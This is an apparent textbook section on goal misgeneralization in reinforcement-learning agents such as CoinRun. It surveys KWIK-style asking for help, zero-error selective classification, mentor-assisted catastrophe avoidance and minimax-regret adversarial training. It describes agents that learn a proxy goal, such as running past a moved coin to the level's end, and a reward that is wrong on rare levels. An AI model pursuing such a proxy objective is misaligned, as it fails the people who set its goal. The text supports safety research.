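$$\hat L = \{h(x) : h \in V\}$$

If all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer, the algorithm gives it too. If they differ, it outputs "I don't know", sees the correct answer, and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

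Suppose a designer lists four objectives for CoinRun: reach the coin, reach the nearest yellow object, reach the right-hand end, and go to the tall wall. All four fit the ordinary levels. The table shows which way the character moves under each objective, with the situations in the least helpful order. A dash marks a deleted objective.

| Situation | Coin | Yellow object | Right-hand end | Tall wall | Result |
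|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | Right | Right | Right | Right | Goes right |
| Tall wall on the left, coin at the right-hand end | Right | Right | Right | Left | Asks, deletes "tall wall" |
| Yellow gem close by on the left, coin at the right-hand end | Right | Left | Right | – | Asks, deletes "yellow object" |
| Coin on the left | Left | – | Right | – | Asks, deletes "right-hand end" |
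| Coin on the left again | Left | – | – | – | Goes left |

The agent asks three times, the maximum for a list of four candidate objectives. It asks only when the candidates disagree, so each answer rules out at least one. If the answers are free of noise, they never rule out the true objective, so the agent asks at most *N* − 1 times for a list of *N*. With a luckier order of levels, it would ask fewer times. If the coin had been on the left in the first unusual level, with the wall still on the right, the answer would have ruled out two objectives at once.

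These requests come exactly where the objectives diverge, whereas Trinh and colleagues' agent rarely asked for help beside a moved coin. If the agent asks only when no single action is best for every surviving objective, it won't ask just because two actions are equally good, such as running right and jumping right while the coin is still ahead. When it does ask, whatever the supervisor does is not the best action for at least one of these objectives, so each request still shortens the list.

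The argument fails if the supervisor makes mistakes, because one wrong answer could permanently eliminate "reach the coin". For random errors, Li and colleagues use a method that adds up each hypothesis's squared errors on the disputed inputs and discards a hypothesis only when there is enough evidence against it. This takes many more requests. Their formula allows up to 185 just to estimate how often a random yes-or-no answer is "yes", to within 0.1 and with 95% reliability.

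### Classifiers that never err

Often nobody is available to answer questions once a system is in use. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied classifiers that learn once from a fixed training set and may then reject inputs. Their strategy labels an input only when all the hypotheses that fit the training data agree on it. If the true hypothesis is in the hypothesis class, the classifier never mislabels an input it accepts.

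El-Yaniv and Wiener call the share of inputs a classifier accepts its coverage. They prove that no strategy with guaranteed zero error can have higher coverage than one that answers exactly when all surviving hypotheses agree. A strategy that also answered when two of them differ would risk an error, because either could be the true one. El-Yaniv and Wiener also point out that the usual practice of thresholding a classifier's scores does not produce this rule. Chow's threshold was optimal for noisy labels, but the labels here have no noise.

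For a finite class of *N* hypotheses and *m* training examples, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no lower than

$$1-\frac{N\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

With four objectives and 1,000 examples, the bound puts coverage at 99.4% or higher with 95% probability. It applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data, so coverage may be far lower on levels with moved coins. The zero-error guarantee holds for inputs from any source, because it requires only that the true hypothesis be among those that agree.

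El-Yaniv and Wiener also show how to apply the strategy to linear classifiers, although infinitely many of them may fit the data. They add the new input to the training set with one label, check whether some linear classifier still fits everything, and repeat the check with the other label. If both labels fit, the strategy rejects the input.

This test would catch the conflict in the earlier two-feature model, where the trained policy went to the wall with 99.6% confidence when *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. A classifier that uses only the wall and one that uses only the coin both fit the training data, but they give this input different labels, so the strategy rejects it. The strategy would do so however strongly the proxy dominated, as long as the coin had some effect on the input.

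### Lists that are wrong, too long or missing

The guarantees fail if the true objective is not on the list. Suppose the designer never thinks of the coin and lists only "reach the right-hand end" and "go to the tall wall". On a level with a moved coin, both objectives require moving right, so the agent repeats the earlier failure and runs past the coin without asking. Because it sees correct answers only after asking, it never gets evidence that the list is incomplete.

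Li and colleagues leave the case where the true hypothesis is not among the candidates as an open problem. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) show in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that, under certain conditions, a classifier can still match the best hypothesis in its class by rejecting some inputs, and that the share it rejects shrinks as training data accumulate. The exact strategy is computationally demanding, so they approximate it. But if the list of candidate objectives omits the coin, an agent that matches the best hypothesis on the list still runs to the wall.

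A longer list is more likely to contain the true objective, but it also makes disagreement more common. The number of requests for help this leads to depends on the structure of the hypotheses. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights among 10 regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. There are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm needs at most 89 requests, whereas memorizing the result for every group could take 1,024. Other classes of hypotheses can require far more requests. For rules that require several yes-or-no features to be present at once, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes with 40 features, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million requests.

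Images make the problem severe even for linear classifiers. A CoinRun image consists of 12,288 color values, and barring coincidences, a linear classifier can fit any labels on that many images. So with fewer training images than that, El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy would reject every new image. They also prove that even in two dimensions, coverage can be zero for any finite training set if the inputs lie on two arcs that curve towards each other. But for data from a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, they show that coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows.

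A deep network can fit far more labelings than a linear classifier, and it comes with no list of candidate objectives. Training produces one setting of the weights. To apply the strategy exactly, a designer would have to check whether any other setting fits all the training data but gives a different answer on a new input, and there is no shortcut for this like the test for linear classifiers. Methods that train diverse models, such as DivDis and D-BAT, can be seen as attempts to find at least one such setting.

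### Weights and restricted classes

Weighting the hypotheses keeps a few far-fetched objectives from causing constant requests for help, because the agent asks only when the objectives that disagree have enough combined weight. This gives up the zero-error guarantee and requires some way to set the weights. The Bayesian learner with prior odds of 999 to 1 for the wall included the coin among its hypotheses, but gave it too little weight to trigger a request. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) analyzes this compromise in a version of KWIK learning that permits some mistakes in exchange for fewer "I don't know"s.

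Restricting the class to rules that a learner can pin down from a reasonable amount of data is not enough by itself if the learner is not allowed to make any mistakes. A common measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every combination of two possible answers. Linear classifiers in a plane have a VC dimension of only 3, yet they include the case with zero coverage.

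### When a mentor can prevent catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) combines weights and a restricted class with a mentor. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability *μ* of avoiding catastrophe, which means any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, so a 99.9% chance at each step leaves only a 37% chance after 1,000 steps.

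The agent never observes these probabilities. Plaut and colleagues measure its regret after *T* steps as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here *π*ᵐ is the mentor's policy and *y*ₜ is the agent's action. To learn anything about inputs it hasn't asked about, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor would take some action for input *x*′, taking that action for a similar input *x* is almost as safe as taking the right action for *x*. The difference in safety is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the inputs.

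Even with this assumption, an algorithm in the general case must query the mentor on a share of steps that does not shrink to zero as *T* grows. Otherwise, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so asking about one section gives the algorithm no information about the others.

Suppose the agent takes a million steps, asks 1,000 questions and faces 32,000 sections, with *L* = 1. It has to guess in nearly all of the sections. In this construction, a wrong action carries at most a 0.0016% risk of catastrophe, and half that on average. But the agent guesses wrong about 484,000 times, which reduces its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

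If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the regret and the query rate go to zero as *T* grows. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. A finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that even the best learner can be forced to make, is sufficient even if an adversary chooses every input.

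The algorithm gives each policy in a finite approximation of the class an equal weight. On randomly chosen steps, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor. On the other steps, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights. If the current input is close to a recorded one where the mentor took the action this policy proposes, the algorithm takes that action. Otherwise it queries the mentor. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and querying the mentor about unfamiliar inputs keeps the harm from each mistake small.

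The agent in this algorithm asks for help because an input is unfamiliar, not because the policies disagree about it. The moved coin is therefore a hard case again, since moving it changes only a few pixels but changes the correct action. If similarity is measured in pixels, local generalization either fails here or holds only with a huge *L*, which makes the guarantee nearly useless for any realistic number of steps.

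Plaut and colleagues reply that the inputs can be any encoding of the agent's situation, and that the agent only needs to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones. An encoding that put levels with a moved coin far from ordinary levels would satisfy the assumption. But someone would have to find a distance measure that is sensitive to the coin's position, and Deep SVDD failed to provide one in the CoinRun experiment. The guarantee also only compares the agent with its mentor, so it means little unless the mentor is nearly always safe.

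### Irreversible environments

In that model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and it is compared with the mentor on the inputs the agent happened to meet. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2026) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments where an action can permanently change what is possible later. In the paper's example, one of two unlabeled actions leads to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other leads to "Hell", with low reward forever. Without help, an agent can't tell which is which, and trying one may be irreversible.

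No action can help an agent already in Hell, so a measure based only on its current options would rate it as successful. Plaut and colleagues therefore compare the total reward of the agent and the mentor when both start in the same state and each follows its own trajectory. They prove that an algorithm can make both the total shortfall and the number of queries grow more slowly than *T*, even with infinitely many states and no resets.

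The proof first modifies an ordinary learning algorithm so that it learns only from randomly timed queries. It then adds requests for help in unfamiliar states, which produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. Finally, it shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe under every suitable definition of the term also tends to end up in states about as good as the mentor's, so it earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

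The guarantee is weak when the encoding has many dimensions. With *n* dimensions, the number of queries may grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constants and other factors, this means asking for help on about 3% of a million steps in one dimension, but 53% in ten dimensions. Reducing the rate to 10% in ten dimensions would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs perfect distances between states, full observation of each state and a known class of policies. It also starts with no knowledge, and they expect an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of queries.

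### Training against an adversary

Designers can also break the tie between objectives before deploying the agent, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. But they had to know that the coin's position mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead use an adversary to search for levels on which the agent does badly. The search doesn't require knowing what proxy the agent has learned.

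The adversary looks for high regret, which here means how far the agent's return on a level falls short of the best possible. Writing *V* for the expected return of policy *π* on level *θ*, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels distinguish the proxy from the intended objective. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the optimum may produce that policy. Minimax-regret training instead minimizes regret on the worst levels the adversary can find. If the proxy policy earns 0 on a distinguishing level where an optimal policy earns 1, its regret there is 1, however rare such levels are.

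Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within *ε* of the minimax optimum is also within *ε* of the best possible return on any mix of levels from the same space. For ordinary training, they prove that misgeneralization is possible when levels that distinguish the candidate objectives are rare enough, but not that it will happen, because they do not model inductive bias.

In practice, the adversary draws levels from the original mix, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains on the kept levels, so a rare level on which it keeps failing can come up repeatedly. Once the agent learns to handle that level, its regret there falls and other levels take its place. A more flexible adversary, ACCEL, also randomly changes the levels it has kept and tests the results.

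The researchers tested these methods in three maze games. In two, a mouse looks for cheese, and the proxy is either the top left corner or a dish. The third is a keys-and-chests game like the earlier one, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid misgeneralization in the corner and chest games and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

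With adversarial training, a 1% share of distinguishing levels was enough in the corner game for every method the researchers tried. ACCEL did best when they gave it the exact regret, which they computed by solving each maze. It was then robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

The exact regret is rarely available outside simple mazes. A practical estimate is the agent's best return so far on a level minus its recent average return there. This works poorly if the agent has never done well on the level, because the low best return makes the regret look small. In the chest game, the agent rarely got high returns on distinguishing levels by chance, since those levels have few chests. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse in that game than ordinary training.

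The adversary must also be able to reach a distinguishing level. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the method could not help when the original mix contained none. When the researchers allowed changes that could, for instance, separate the cheese from the corner, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even when the original mix had no distinguishing levels. This works only if the designers' simulator or level editor can produce such situations.

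The reward must also be correct on these unusual levels. In a maze, a program can check whether the mouse reached the cheese, but a reward written for ordinary situations may be wrong in the rare cases the adversary tends to select. Training would then teach the agent the wrong objective more thoroughly. If no level that distinguishes the objectives is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work on asking an expert for help as one alternative.
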